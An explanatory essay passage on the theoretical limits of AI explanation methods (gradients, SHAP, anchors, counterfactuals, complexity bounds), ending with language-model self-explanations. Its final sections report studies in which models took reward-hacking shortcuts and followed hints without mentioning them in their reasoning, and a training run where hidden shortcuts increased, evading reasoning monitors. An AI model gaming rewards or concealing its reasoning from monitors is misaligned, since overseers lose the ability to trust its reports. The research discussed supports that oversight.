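w(a, b) = 2a + 3b − 0.001 · sin(10,000(a − 1))

The ripple never changes an output by more than 0.001, but for the applicant at (1, 1) it changes the slope for income from 2 to −8. Someone who relied on the gradient would expect a raise to lower the score, but a raise of one unit adds 2 points, give or take 0.001. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are fully uninformative for the class of differentiable functions within some small distance of a linear one. The reader could learn far more by running the model at two incomes one unit apart, which gives the underlying slope to within 0.002.

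The gradient of a shallow decision tree shows why the definition doesn't simply count the functions an explanation rules out. The gradient is zero for nearly every applicant. A reader who sees the zero can conclude that no split falls exactly on this applicant's values, which rules out some trees. But moving the split in a ruled-out tree very slightly produces another tree that has the right gradient and the same outputs for everyone in the sample. The explanation therefore rules out infinitely many functions without revealing anything about how the model treats other people.

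### Results for each method

The main theorems assume continuous features and a population that covers the whole input space. In the table, steepness means how fast the output can change.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limited steepness whose slopes also change at a limited rate; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
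| Interventional SHAP | All trees; additive models made of such trees | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | All trees | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | None shown | All trees |
| Weak counterfactual | All trees; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with limited steepness |
| Strong counterfactual | None shown | All trees; all continuous or differentiable functions |

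For gradients, the proof uses the same kind of ripple as the example above. Nobody in a random sample is exactly like the applicant, so there is always a small gap between the applicant and the nearest sampled person. Take any function g with the right output for the applicant. Within the gap, we can bend g to give it whatever slope s the explanation reports. With one feature, the new function is

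g̃(x) = g(x) + (1/k) · sin( k (s − g′(x₀)) (x − x₀) ) · φ(x)

where φ equals 1 at the applicant and falls smoothly to 0 before it reaches the nearest sampled person. A larger k makes the ripple lower but leaves its slope at x₀ the same. The new function gives every sampled person the same output as g, so the reported slope hasn't ruled out anything in the sample.

Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't prevent this, because the slope can still change within an arbitrarily small gap. What helps is a limit on how fast the slope changes. If that rate is at most β, the output stays close to the straight line that the gradient describes:

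|f(x₀ + t) − f(x₀) − s·t| ≤ (β/2) · t²

If the slope at a point is a positive number s, and the slope changes at a rate of at most β, then any increase smaller than 2s/β is certain to raise the output. For the function h in the first section, the slope for income was 2 at the applicant's position, and it changes at a rate of at most 16 between incomes of 1 and 2. The formula therefore guarantees that a raise of less than 0.25 units helps, although raises of up to about 0.62 units would in fact help. If the reader knew only that β was at most 1,600, the guarantee would cover only raises of less than 0.0025 units.

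Using outputs from all over the input space doesn't make SHAP safe, because interventional scores depend only on the average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. With continuous features, the probability that a random person exactly matches the applicant's income, or any other feature, is zero. So we can build a tree that has the applicant's SHAP scores and gives the sampled people any outputs we like. We copy f wherever an input shares a value with the applicant, put each sampled person in a tiny leaf, and adjust the outputs somewhere else to restore the average.

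The adjustment can be too small to notice. Suppose we raise the credit scores of 1,000 sampled people by 500 points each, and each person's leaf contains a billionth of the population. This raises the average by 0.0005 points, which we can cancel out by lowering the scores of half the population by 0.001 points.

A shallow tree leaves no room for such adjustments. For example, a tree might have one split on a single feature that is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If an applicant at 0.3 has an output of 1 and a SHAP score of 0.4, the average output must be 0.6. If another applicant at 0.8 has an output of 0, the tree outputs 1 up to the split and 0 beyond it, so the split must be at 0.6 to give that average. Without the SHAP score, the split could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. In the proof for deeper trees, the sampled people also take up every leaf, so none is left to correct the average.

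The result for additive models is more surprising, because these models seem ideal for SHAP. They have no interactions, and each score is exactly the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. But that height is only one point on the curve, and if the curves are deep trees, they can take any values for the people in the sample and still have the right averages.

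Correlation can make SHAP uninformative even for simple functions. Günther and colleagues consider a model that is constant within each cell of a known grid and two features that are always equal, so every real person is on the grid's diagonal. To compute the interventional scores, the software also runs the model on unequal values, which no real person has. The outputs off the diagonal could be anything, so a reader who already knows the average output learns nothing from the scores about real people outside the applicant's own cell. On the same grid, SHAP is informative if the population covers every cell.

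An anchor describes a whole region. If its precision is 1, everyone in the region gets the applicant's label, even if the model is a very deep tree. At any lower precision, some people in the region get a different label, and the anchor doesn't show which ones. For any sample of other people in the region, and any labels we choose for them, some deep tree assigns those labels without changing the anchor's precision, because it can place the remaining exceptions elsewhere in the region.

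A weak counterfactual adds just one labelled point. A deep tree or a continuous function can fit that point along with any sample, but a shallow tree may not have enough leaves. Suppose the lender's model is a tree of depth 2, which has at most four leaves, and income is its only feature. It refuses an applicant who earns £50,000. It could also approve someone who earns £60,000, refuse someone at £70,000 and approve someone at £80,000. These four decisions alternate, so they take all four leaves. Now the applicant learns that the model would approve an income of £40,000. Adding that decision to the other four would take a fifth leaf, so the counterfactual is informative because it rules out that combination of decisions for the other three people.

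In a tree of depth K, 2ᴷ − 1 leaves are still unknown after the prediction, and 2ᴷ − 2 after the counterfactual. At depth 6, the counterfactual reduces the number from 63 to 62. It still counts as informative, but the alternating pattern it rules out now involves 63 other people.

We learn more from a weak counterfactual if we know a limit on how fast the function's output can change and the explanation includes the output at the counterfactual. If that output is 0.2 above the threshold and the function changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, everyone within 0.1 units of the counterfactual gets the same label.

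A strong counterfactual needs no such knowledge, because it guarantees that anyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is gets the applicant's label. The usual shortcuts, such as searching for the smallest change to a single feature, lose this guarantee. Günther and colleagues show that the result of a single-feature search is uninformative for complex functions, because the search covers only straight lines through the applicant, and a random person almost never falls exactly on one.

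The paper's original title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, was too strong, because strong counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions are informative for arbitrarily complex functions. However, common software doesn't guarantee either kind of explanation.

### Two ways to make an explanation informative

An ordinary explanation can be informative if the reader knows that the function is simple or smooth. For a shallow tree, the explanation adds little, since the lender could show the applicant the whole tree. Smoothness is more promising because a smooth model can still be large and accurate. Günther and colleagues cite work on image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, so their slopes change slowly. A developer who limits curvature during training and publishes the limit would let readers judge how far they can rely on a gradient.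 This wouldn't help with boosted trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

The alternative is to attach a guarantee to the explanation itself. Günther and colleagues call an explanation E locally stable if, for all inputs x and y within a distance r of the applicant,

‖E(f, x) − E(f, y)‖ ≤ δ · ‖x − y‖

The applicant then receives r and δ along with the explanation. If the slope for income is 2, δ is 4 and r is 0.5, a raise of 0.5 units must add at least 0.5 points to the output. For functions of limited steepness, a gradient is informative only with this guarantee. Stability has to hold only near this applicant, so the model can be arbitrarily irregular elsewhere.

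Testing many inputs isn't enough to establish the guarantee. If an anchor's developer tries 1,000 random inputs in the region and all get the same label, the true precision could still be as low as 99.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Under the theorem, 99.7% is as uninformative for deep trees as 50%. Ruling out any exceptions requires a proof about the model, which can be very hard to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al., 2026) shows that computing even highly simplified versions of local explanations with provable guarantees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds them efficiently in every case. The paper also gives efficient algorithms for some guaranteed explanations of a model as a whole, including for certain neural networks and tree ensembles.

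An applicant may also distrust a guarantee that comes from the lender. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an outside auditor, or a group of users, who collect the model's decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. The paper treats each explanation as a region plus a simple function that should match the model there, and proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries an auditor needs. Auditing is difficult when the regions are small. Suppose there are ten independent features, and the region around an applicant covers a tenth of the population on each. Only one person in 10 billion falls inside it, so pooling the explanations of a million customers would probably not turn up anyone else in the region to check.

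### How strict the definition is

The paper's first version concluded that without such guarantees, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. The theorems don't support a claim that strong. If an anchor that covers our applicant has a precision of 95%, and we draw 100 other people it covers, we can expect about 95 of them to get the applicant's label. The anchor still counts as uninformative for deep trees because, for any 100 people, some tree with the same anchor gives all of them the opposite label. But we can pick that tree only after seeing the sample. If the lender trained the model beforehand, the probability that all 100 people get the opposite label is 0.05¹⁰⁰.

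SHAP scores also contain some information of this kind. If the applicant scores 620 and the SHAP scores sum to −60, the population average is 680. If all credit scores lie between 300 and 850, the average for the next 1,000 random applicants has a more than 99% chance of being within 30 points of 680. This is tangible information about the model, but it isn't information about income or savings, which is what people look for in the individual SHAP scores.

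Under this definition, therefore, an explanation must make some combination of outputs impossible, not just unlikely. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) had earlier proposed measures that use probabilities. One of them, sufficiency, is roughly the share of inputs with the same prediction among those an explanation applies to. By that measure, an anchor with a precision of 95% is much better than one with 50%. This seems the better standard for judging what will probably happen to similar applicants, but an auditor who must be certain about particular people needs the stricter one.

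Günther and colleagues argue that nobody can judge an explanation method by considering each explanation in isolation. All practical methods look at the model's behaviour on other inputs, so their explanations necessarily limit what the function can be. A lender might object that applicants only want the reasons for one decision, but the argument is a good answer to the claim that those reasons have no implications beyond it. For example, "Your income was too low" means little unless a different income could have changed the result.

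But those implications may concern changed versions of the same applicant, which the definition doesn't count. An ICE curve shows exactly what the model would output if only the applicant's income changed. If the other features are continuous, no random person shares all of the applicant's other values, so by the reasoning in the proofs the curve is uninformative for continuous functions. A weak counterfactual is also uninformative, although it gives a refused applicant one set of changes that the model would definitely accept. These theorems therefore don't show that either explanation is useless to an applicant who wants recourse.

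Conversely, an informative explanation may leave out what the reader needs. If the lender's model could be any function of a steady job and a clean payment record, SHAP scores of ½ and ½ are informative because they rule out a model that uses only the job. But the scores are the same whether the model requires both (AND) or either one (OR).

The results also don't specify how simple a function has to be in practice. For gradients, β = 0 gives the linear functions, for which the explanation reveals everything, and the information disappears as β grows without limit. Günther and colleagues leave open which values in between allow useful explanations. For trees, the limit on depth can be almost meaningless. A sum of 400 boosted trees of depth 6 can be written as a single tree of depth at most 2,400. If the reader knows only that limit, SHAP formally counts as informative, but the proof relies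 on a sample large enough to put points in all 2²⁴⁰⁰ leaves.

Whether an explanation is informative also depends on what the reader already knows. A developer who knows that the model is a small tree can learn more from a SHAP score than a customer who doesn't. Prior knowledge can also make an explanation redundant. A reader who already knows that the function is linear with a slope of 1 for every feature learns nothing from the gradient.

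Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, these results describe the worst case over a class of functions. Training may tend to produce networks smoother than the worst case, but someone reading a gradient can't rely on this without knowing how smooth the particular network is.

### Several explanations together

In the first version of their paper, Günther and colleagues remarked that uninformative explanations stay uninformative however many are combined. The revised paper proves this for gradients, SHAP scores and weak counterfactuals in the complex classes above. With several gradients, for example, we can bend the function separately around each explained person because the gaps needn't overlap. A lender could therefore publish the gradient for every past customer, and readers would still learn nothing certain about new customers beyond what the past predictions already revealed.

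The remark was wrong for anchors. Günther and colleagues now note that overlapping anchors with exceptions can combine into one without exceptions. Suppose one rule covers incomes from £20,000 to £30,000, which is 10% of the population, and 90% of those people get the label "refuse". The exceptions are then 1% of the population. A second rule covers incomes from £20,000 to £40,000, which is 20% of the population, and 95% of those people get the label "refuse". Its exceptions are also 1% of the population, and they must be the same people, because the second range includes the first. So the model refuses practically everyone between £30,000 and £40,000, although you can't tell this from either rule alone.

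This works perfectly only if the precisions are exact. Real software estimates them from samples, but the reasoning still holds approximately. If the exceptions to each rule make up between 0.9% and 1.1% of the population, at most 0.2% can be in the upper range, so the model refuses at least 98% of the people there. Comparing overlapping rules could be an easy way to learn more from explanations a lender already produces.

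### Measuring the amount of information

A practitioner can't use a yes-or-no definition to choose between two informative explanations. Many practitioners would need help choosing. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, and 44% said they had struggled with not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

When the class of functions is finite, we can measure the information in an explanation by counting the functions it rules out. With the same two yes/no features and a yes/no output, eight functions return yes for our applicant, who has both features. SHAP scores of ½ and ½, with a person who has neither feature as the baseline, leave only AND and OR. If all eight functions were equally likely, reducing them to two provides 2 bits of information, and one more bit would identify the function. A counterfactual showing that the applicant would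 be rejected without the job leaves four functions, so it provides only 1 bit, but it may well be more useful to this applicant than the SHAP scores.

With 20 yes/no features, identifying the function after seeing one prediction takes another 1,048,575 bits. Twenty SHAP scores between −1 and 1, each printed to three decimal places, provide at most about 220 bits. This calculation treats all functions as equally likely, which is unrealistic for trained models. A reader who knows more about the model needs fewer bits.

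*The Query Channel* (2026) also counts in bits, but it measures how much information a program gains about the explanation by running the model with some features hidden. Identifying which 3 of 20 features matter takes about 10.2 bits, because there are 1,140 possible sets. If each run provides at most half a bit, the program needs at least 21 runs. This helps anyone who has to budget for the runs, but it doesn't measure how much a reader learns from the finished explanation.

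Other researchers measure an explanation by the number of queries it saves. *XAudit* (2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions are sensitive to a given feature. For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough. For example, if the model is 2a + 3b with an approval threshold of 8 and our applicant is at (1, 1), the counterfactual is the nearest approved input in straight-line distance, about (1.46, 1.69). The changes are in the ratio 2 to 3, the same as the weights, and a feature with zero weight wouldn't change. For decision trees, the audit uses the path of splits behind each decision, and in the worst case the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

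That one counterfactual reveals the lender's entire approval boundary, which an applicant might welcome but a lender might not. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) treats this as a security risk and shows that a few well-chosen queries can recover a linear model's exact parameters. It adds that the number of queries needed to copy a model completely is unknown for many other classes. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) relates the number of counterfactuals to the error of the copy. The relationship is exact for convex boundaries with the closest counterfactuals, probabilistic for a common type of neural network, and approximate when the counterfactuals aren't the closest. So how much a counterfactual reveals depends on both its quality and the shape of the model, as in the theorems of Günther and colleagues.

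One can also test how well a simple explanation of a real model predicts the model's outputs nearby. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) did this on four data sets with progressively smaller neighbourhoods. As the neighbourhood shrank, the error of every method fell by a factor of about three on census data and 1.7 on two regression tasks. More samples helped only up to a point, because a linear model with five coefficients can't match the function exactly however much data it uses. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, shrinking the neighbourhood didn't reduce the error, apparently because the model had little local structure for a linear explanation to capture.

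## Can a complete explanation be short enough to understand?

A local explanation leaves most of the model for the reader to guess. A complete explanation would leave nothing to guess, and many models already have one, because their published code and weights determine every output. But these are too long for a person to absorb, as *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) illustrates. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person who never slept would read about 4 billion bits a year. A network with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has 16 billion bits of weights in a common format, so reading them once would take four years. No one could memorize them either, since the record for reciting digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

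The weights may be a longer description of the function than necessary. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program prints it. For a typical record of two million coin tosses, no program that prints the record is much shorter than the record. The programming language makes little difference, because a program in one language runs in another once we add an interpreter of fixed length.

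### Counting the possible explanations

Suppose a lender's model takes 20 yes/no features and returns yes or no. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applicants, and each could get either answer, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible models. A page of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each contains 24,000 bits, so there are at most 2^24,000 different pages. Under any fixed rule for reading them, each page can fully specify at most one model. At most one model in 2^1,024,576 therefore has a complete one-page explanation. Better notation can't raise this limit, because it doesn't increase the number of possible pages.

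A complete explanation of any of these models fits in 44 pages, which is enough space to print the answer for every applicant in order. With 30 features, the same list takes almost 45,000 pages. Few functions have a much shorter description than this list, and fewer than one in a million have one that is more than 20 bits shorter.

The count shows that functions with short complete explanations are extremely rare, but a lender doesn't pick a model at random from all possible functions. A decision tree with three splits can be fully described in one sentence, and training may well favour functions with a lot of regularity. So we can't infer from the count whether a particular trained model has a short complete explanation.

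### Explanations without errors

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to individual models. Rao defines an explanation of a model f as another function g that approximates it, and counts g as interpretable if its complexity K(g) is below some limit. Rao proves that any explanation less complex than the model must give a different output from the model for at least one input.

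The theorem follows almost entirely from the definitions. If g gives the same output as f for every input, then g and f are the same function, so they have the same shortest program. An explanation shorter than that program must therefore be wrong for at least one input, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any more error than one wrong answer among 1,048,576 applicants.

For example, suppose the lender's model approves everyone with a clean payment record and refuses everyone else, but reverses the decision for 10,000 possible applicants who have nothing in common. Specifying these exceptions takes about 81,000 bits, so a complete explanation is more than three pages long. Yet the rule about payment records is right for 99% of the possible applicants.

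Rao also argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. The proof assumes that the error stops being negligible once the model is complex enough, but our example shows that this isn't always true. With 30 features, the list of exceptions could fill thousands of pages while the one-line rule was still 99% right. The conclusion holds if "negligible" means zero.

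Short explanations are bad for functions without any regularity. For almost every function of 20 yes/no features, no one-page explanation gets even 59% of the answers right. The method behind Rao's proof shows why. Any given page agrees with a random function on about half of the inputs, and much better agreement is so unlikely that probably none of the 2^24,000 possible pages achieves it. But Rao's claim about much longer explanations can't be right. Rao states that for nearly every yes/no function, even an explanation almost as long as the full list of answers is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. An explanation could list the correct answers for 60% of the inputs and, for the rest, give whichever single answer is right more often. It would be right for at least 80% of the inputs and take about 60% of the space of the full list.

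Smooth functions are easier to approximate, and Rao gives an upper limit on how long their explanations need to be. Such an explanation divides the inputs into a grid and lists one output for each cell. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and we accept errors of up to 0.1. Two features then need 64 cells, and ten need about a trillion. The list can be far shorter if real applicants occupy only a thin slice of the space, because it has to cover only that slice.

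These figures are for one way of writing an explanation, and a better way may exist. A function that returns its first feature needs a trillion cells on the grid but only one sentence in words. It is also a counterexample to Rao's claim that every such function has a minimum error for explanations of a given length. Rao also argues that an explanation of a small region needs only a handful of bits, but this argument relies on a program that returns the right output for each cell and leaves out the space needed to store those outputs. The argument works only if the region is so small that a single output is accurate enough for all of it.

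### Four conditions that can't all hold

Rao's theorem takes the model as given, so a lender might avoid it by choosing a simpler model. Suzuki and Wang also consider how well the model performs. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. The environment is the true relation between inputs and outputs, such as between requests and good replies.

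Take an input x and the correct output y, and let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to y. If e is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x, then

−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The first term measures performance. It is zero when the model gives the correct output a probability of 1 and, with logarithms to base 2, rises by 1 each time that probability halves. The term is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure for language models. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits a character can take, which is 7 for plain English text. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and its average over the environment is Suzuki and Wang's measure of complexity. The constant c is the same for every model, input and output.

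An explanation counts as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for any output to any desired precision. The proof uses these probabilities to encode y, with shorter codewords for likelier outputs. The codeword for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the codeword form a program that produces y, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The remaining logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

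Suppose the shortest program for a long report is 100,000 bits long and the model's first term is 40,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation needs about 60,000 bits, or roughly 8,600 characters. A better model has a smaller first term, so its explanation must be longer.

Nobody has a good mathematical definition of interpretability, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead. A short explanation may still be impossible to understand, but nobody can understand one that is too long to read. Proving that no short explanation exists is therefore enough to prove that no understandable one does. This also rules out long explanations that are easy because they are repetitive, like a million copies of "01", since a short program could print them and would itself be a short explanation.

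### How much the inequality rules out

The inequality doesn't rule out any explanation of a single yes/no decision by the lender, however short. A program can always print the output, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of y, and here y is a single word. For the same reason, the inequality never requires the explanation of a chatbot's reply to be much longer than the reply. To get a stronger result, we have to treat many outputs as one. If y is the list of correct decisions for all 1,048,576 applicants, a model that makes no mistakes needs an explanation about as long as the shortest program for the list, which is essentially Rao's theorem again.

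An environment can also be complex because it is random. A million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits, but "each toss is fair" is a short and completely faithful explanation of the best possible model. The inequality allows this because its first term is a million even for the best model. It requires a long explanation only when the outputs are predictable but no short program produces them, as with a long list of arbitrary facts that the model has learned.

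The constant in the inequality depends on the program that interprets the explanation. This program represents what the reader already knows. If it already contained the model's weights, the model's name would be a complete explanation, and the constant would be so far below zero that the inequality would hold for an explanation of any length.

There is also no general way to check how complex an environment is, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Writing a short program that produces an object shows that its complexity is low. Showing that it is high requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever, with no general way to tell which. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and rely on the hypothesis that no short program writes good text. Their evidence is that text generators performed poorly until models became very large. This makes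 the hypothesis plausible, but a short program may exist that researchers have failed to find.

Even a short and perfectly faithful explanation may not help anyone. Given the loan data, a lender's training code and random seed can determine every weight of the model. The code may fit on a few pages, but an applicant who reads it won't learn why the model refused them. Suzuki and Wang's measure doesn't include the time it takes to compute the outputs from the explanation, and they suggest adding it in future work.

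The easiest solution is to give up complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to do this and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. One of their results shows how little performance can be lost this way. An environment can be arbitrarily complex even though a model with a short complete explanation performs almost as well as possible in it. In their construction, the true probabilities of two outcomes differ very slightly from a simple pattern, and specifying which outcome is more likely takes a very long description. The simple model ignores this difference, which barely affects its performance.

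Suzuki and Wang's theorem shows that some explanations must leave things out, but not that SHAP or LIME leaves out the right things. Suzuki and Wang therefore go too far when they treat it as a justification for existing explanation methods on the grounds that those methods aren't designed to be completely faithful.

### Good simple approximations

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies how deep a decision tree must be to approximate a yes/no classifier to a given accuracy. The paper measures a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of tests on any path.

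Suppose a model approves everyone inside a circle on a chart of income and savings, and we use a decision tree to explain it. If the tree can test only income, it can't distinguish people who have the same income but different savings, so for some populations every such tree makes many mistakes. If each test can use any straight line on the chart, some tree will be as accurate as we like. But the tree may need to be deeper when more applicants are close to the circle's edge, and no fixed depth is enough for every population.

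The problem disappears if nobody is close to the circle's edge. Suppose a ring around the circle, a tenth as wide as the circle's radius, contains no one. The sides of an octagon fit within that ring, so a tree with eight tests, one for each side, classifies everyone correctly. If the ring is only a hundredth as wide as the radius, the polygon needs 23 sides.

Bressan and colleagues prove that every classifier behaves in one of these three ways, as long as the tests come from a simple enough class. If each level of accuracy has a limit on tree depth that holds for all populations, then one fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy, so the trees don't have to keep getting deeper as we ask for more accuracy.

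This is encouraging, but the fixed depth can be large, and even a tree of modest depth can have a huge number of endpoints. Any model with 20 yes/no features has a perfect tree of depth 20, which tests each feature in turn. Following one applicant through it takes at most 20 steps, but the whole tree can have 1,048,576 endpoints, one for every possible applicant. Bressan and colleagues prove that good trees exist, but they leave open how much data or computation it takes to find one.

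### Rules with a guarantee

An approximation that is right for 99% of applicants doesn't tell a particular applicant whether they are in the other 1%. Logic-based explanations avoid this problem by guaranteeing something about a single prediction. The critics of SHAP relied on one kind, minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Explainability is Not a Game* calls these abductive explanations and pairs them with contrastive ones, minimal sets of features that can change the prediction when they vary and the rest stay fixed.

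For the applicant with a steady job and a clean payment record, these explanations differ between the AND and OR models, whereas the SHAP scores were the same for both.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive: what guarantees approval | Job and record together | Job alone, or record alone |
| Contrastive: what could reverse it | Job alone, or record alone | Job and record together |

Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and a program that has found all explanations of one kind can compute all those of the other.

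An abductive explanation can serve as a rule, like an anchor, but without exceptions. That guarantee makes it hard to compute. To find one, a program can start with all the features fixed and release them one at a time, fixing a feature again if the prediction could then change. With 100 features, this takes 100 checks, but each check covers every combination of the released features. If the features are yes/no and 90 have been released, there are about 1.2 × 10²⁷ combinations, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 39 billion years.

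Software therefore uses automated reasoning programs, which can use the model's structure to rule out many combinations at once. This often saves a lot of time, but the hardness results of Bassan and colleagues in the previous section mean that no known method is fast for every model. For some types of model, dedicated algorithms find an explanation quickly. In a single decision tree, for example, a program only has to check whether the fixed values rule out every path to a different answer.

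The explanations can also be long, even for a model that is easy to describe. Suppose a model approves applicants who have an even number of its 20 features. That sentence explains the model completely. But changing any one feature reverses the decision, so every abductive explanation has to list all 20 features and covers only one applicant. Describing all the approvals would take 524,288 such rules. A model can therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity and still require a very long list of rules.

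Sometimes each explanation is short, but there are too many to read. If a model approves anyone with at least 11 of 20 features, any 11 features guarantee approval for an applicant who has all 20. Each set of 11 is an abductive explanation, so that applicant has 167,960 of them, all equally valid. A lender who shows only one may give the impression that the other nine features don't matter.

A rule can be long partly because its guarantee is so strict. The guarantee covers every possible combination of features, including combinations that no real applicant has, so the rule may need extra conditions just to exclude those. The basic definition also fixes each feature in the rule at its exact value. If income is recorded to the pound, a rule that includes income applies only to people who earn exactly the same amount. An anchor can use a range of incomes and ignore improbable applicants, which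 makes it shorter and applicable to more people, but it loses the guarantee because it allows exceptions.

### Using models that nobody can explain

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects explanations to fall further behind as models grow. Because people can absorb only so much, an explanation of a larger model has to leave out a larger share of what the model does. This is plausible, but the number of parameters isn't a reliable measure of complexity. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a much smaller one that could perform as well if trained alone. If so, some of the extra parameters may add little that needs explaining.

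Sarkar argues that explanations falling behind models may matter less than it seems, because people can use a model before anyone can explain it. Astronomers accurately predicted the planets' movements for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Someone who writes a small program to correct spelling may not care that it mishandles technical terms, since they can fix those by hand. Studies of media recommendations and search suggestions found that people rarely wanted explanations in everyday use, and that reading them could take more effort than it saved.

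People also accept very incomplete explanations from each other. An employee who arrives late can say that the bus was cancelled, and nobody asks what happened in their brain. The answer works because both sides understand what the question is about. Sarkar suggests that users of very large models will need a way to specify which part of the model's behaviour they want to understand. This is consistent with the mathematics, which rules out short complete explanations for some models but can still allow short answers to specific questions.

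In Sarkar's examples, unlike in lending, the user can see when the model is wrong. Astronomers could compare their predictions with the sky, and a writer can spot a bad correction. A lender finds out which approved applicants fail to repay, but usually can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The model could reject applicants who would have repaid for years without anyone noticing, and those applicants would have no outcome to cite as evidence of the mistake. Sarkar agrees that explanations are essential where mistakes have serious consequences, and expects the same large models to be used for both trivial and important tasks.

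## Do explanations of language models escape these limits?

Unlike a credit model, a chatbot will generate an explanation of its answer when asked. A language model takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. The chatbot's explanation is therefore more text from the same model. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer. Developers and auditors can also explain a model's output with scores for the words in the prompt or descriptions of what happens inside the network.

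People draw a different conclusion from each kind of explanation. They tend to take written reasoning as a list of what led to the answer. If a chart highlights a word in the prompt, they'll expect that removing the word would change the answer. Descriptions of internal activity seem to offer the most, because they appear to show what the model was really thinking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces one such method, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

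### The model's own account

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses the term self-explanation for the reasons a language model gives for its own output. Reasons given after the answer can't have influenced it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning can influence the answer, because the model reads it when producing each later token. But it may still leave out the factors that determined the answer.

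To test this, researchers need cases where they already know one of the causes. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic created such cases for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models used the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

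These rates may be unusually low, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. When a task is too hard to solve without written steps, more of the relevant reasoning has to appear in the text. Developers rely on this when they read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

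Training can also make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In the results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent, so a developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

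In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The penalised run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Even at the end of it, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

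Given these results, written reasoning is much better evidence of what a model used than of what it didn't. A hint mentioned in the reasoning probably mattered, but we learn little when a hint isn't mentioned, just as a SHAP score of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant.

Users have trouble judging such accounts from the text alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. The study measured trust in the answers, not whether people believed the explanations listed the true causes, but someone who finds an explanation convincing has little reason to look for a missing hint.

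### Scores for the words in a prompt

Word scores don't depend on the model's own account. Software computes them by deleting words or following slopes, as it does for a credit model, but someone first has to decide which output to explain. A reply of 300 tokens consists of 300 predictions, and the log probability of the whole reply y to a prompt x is their sum:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

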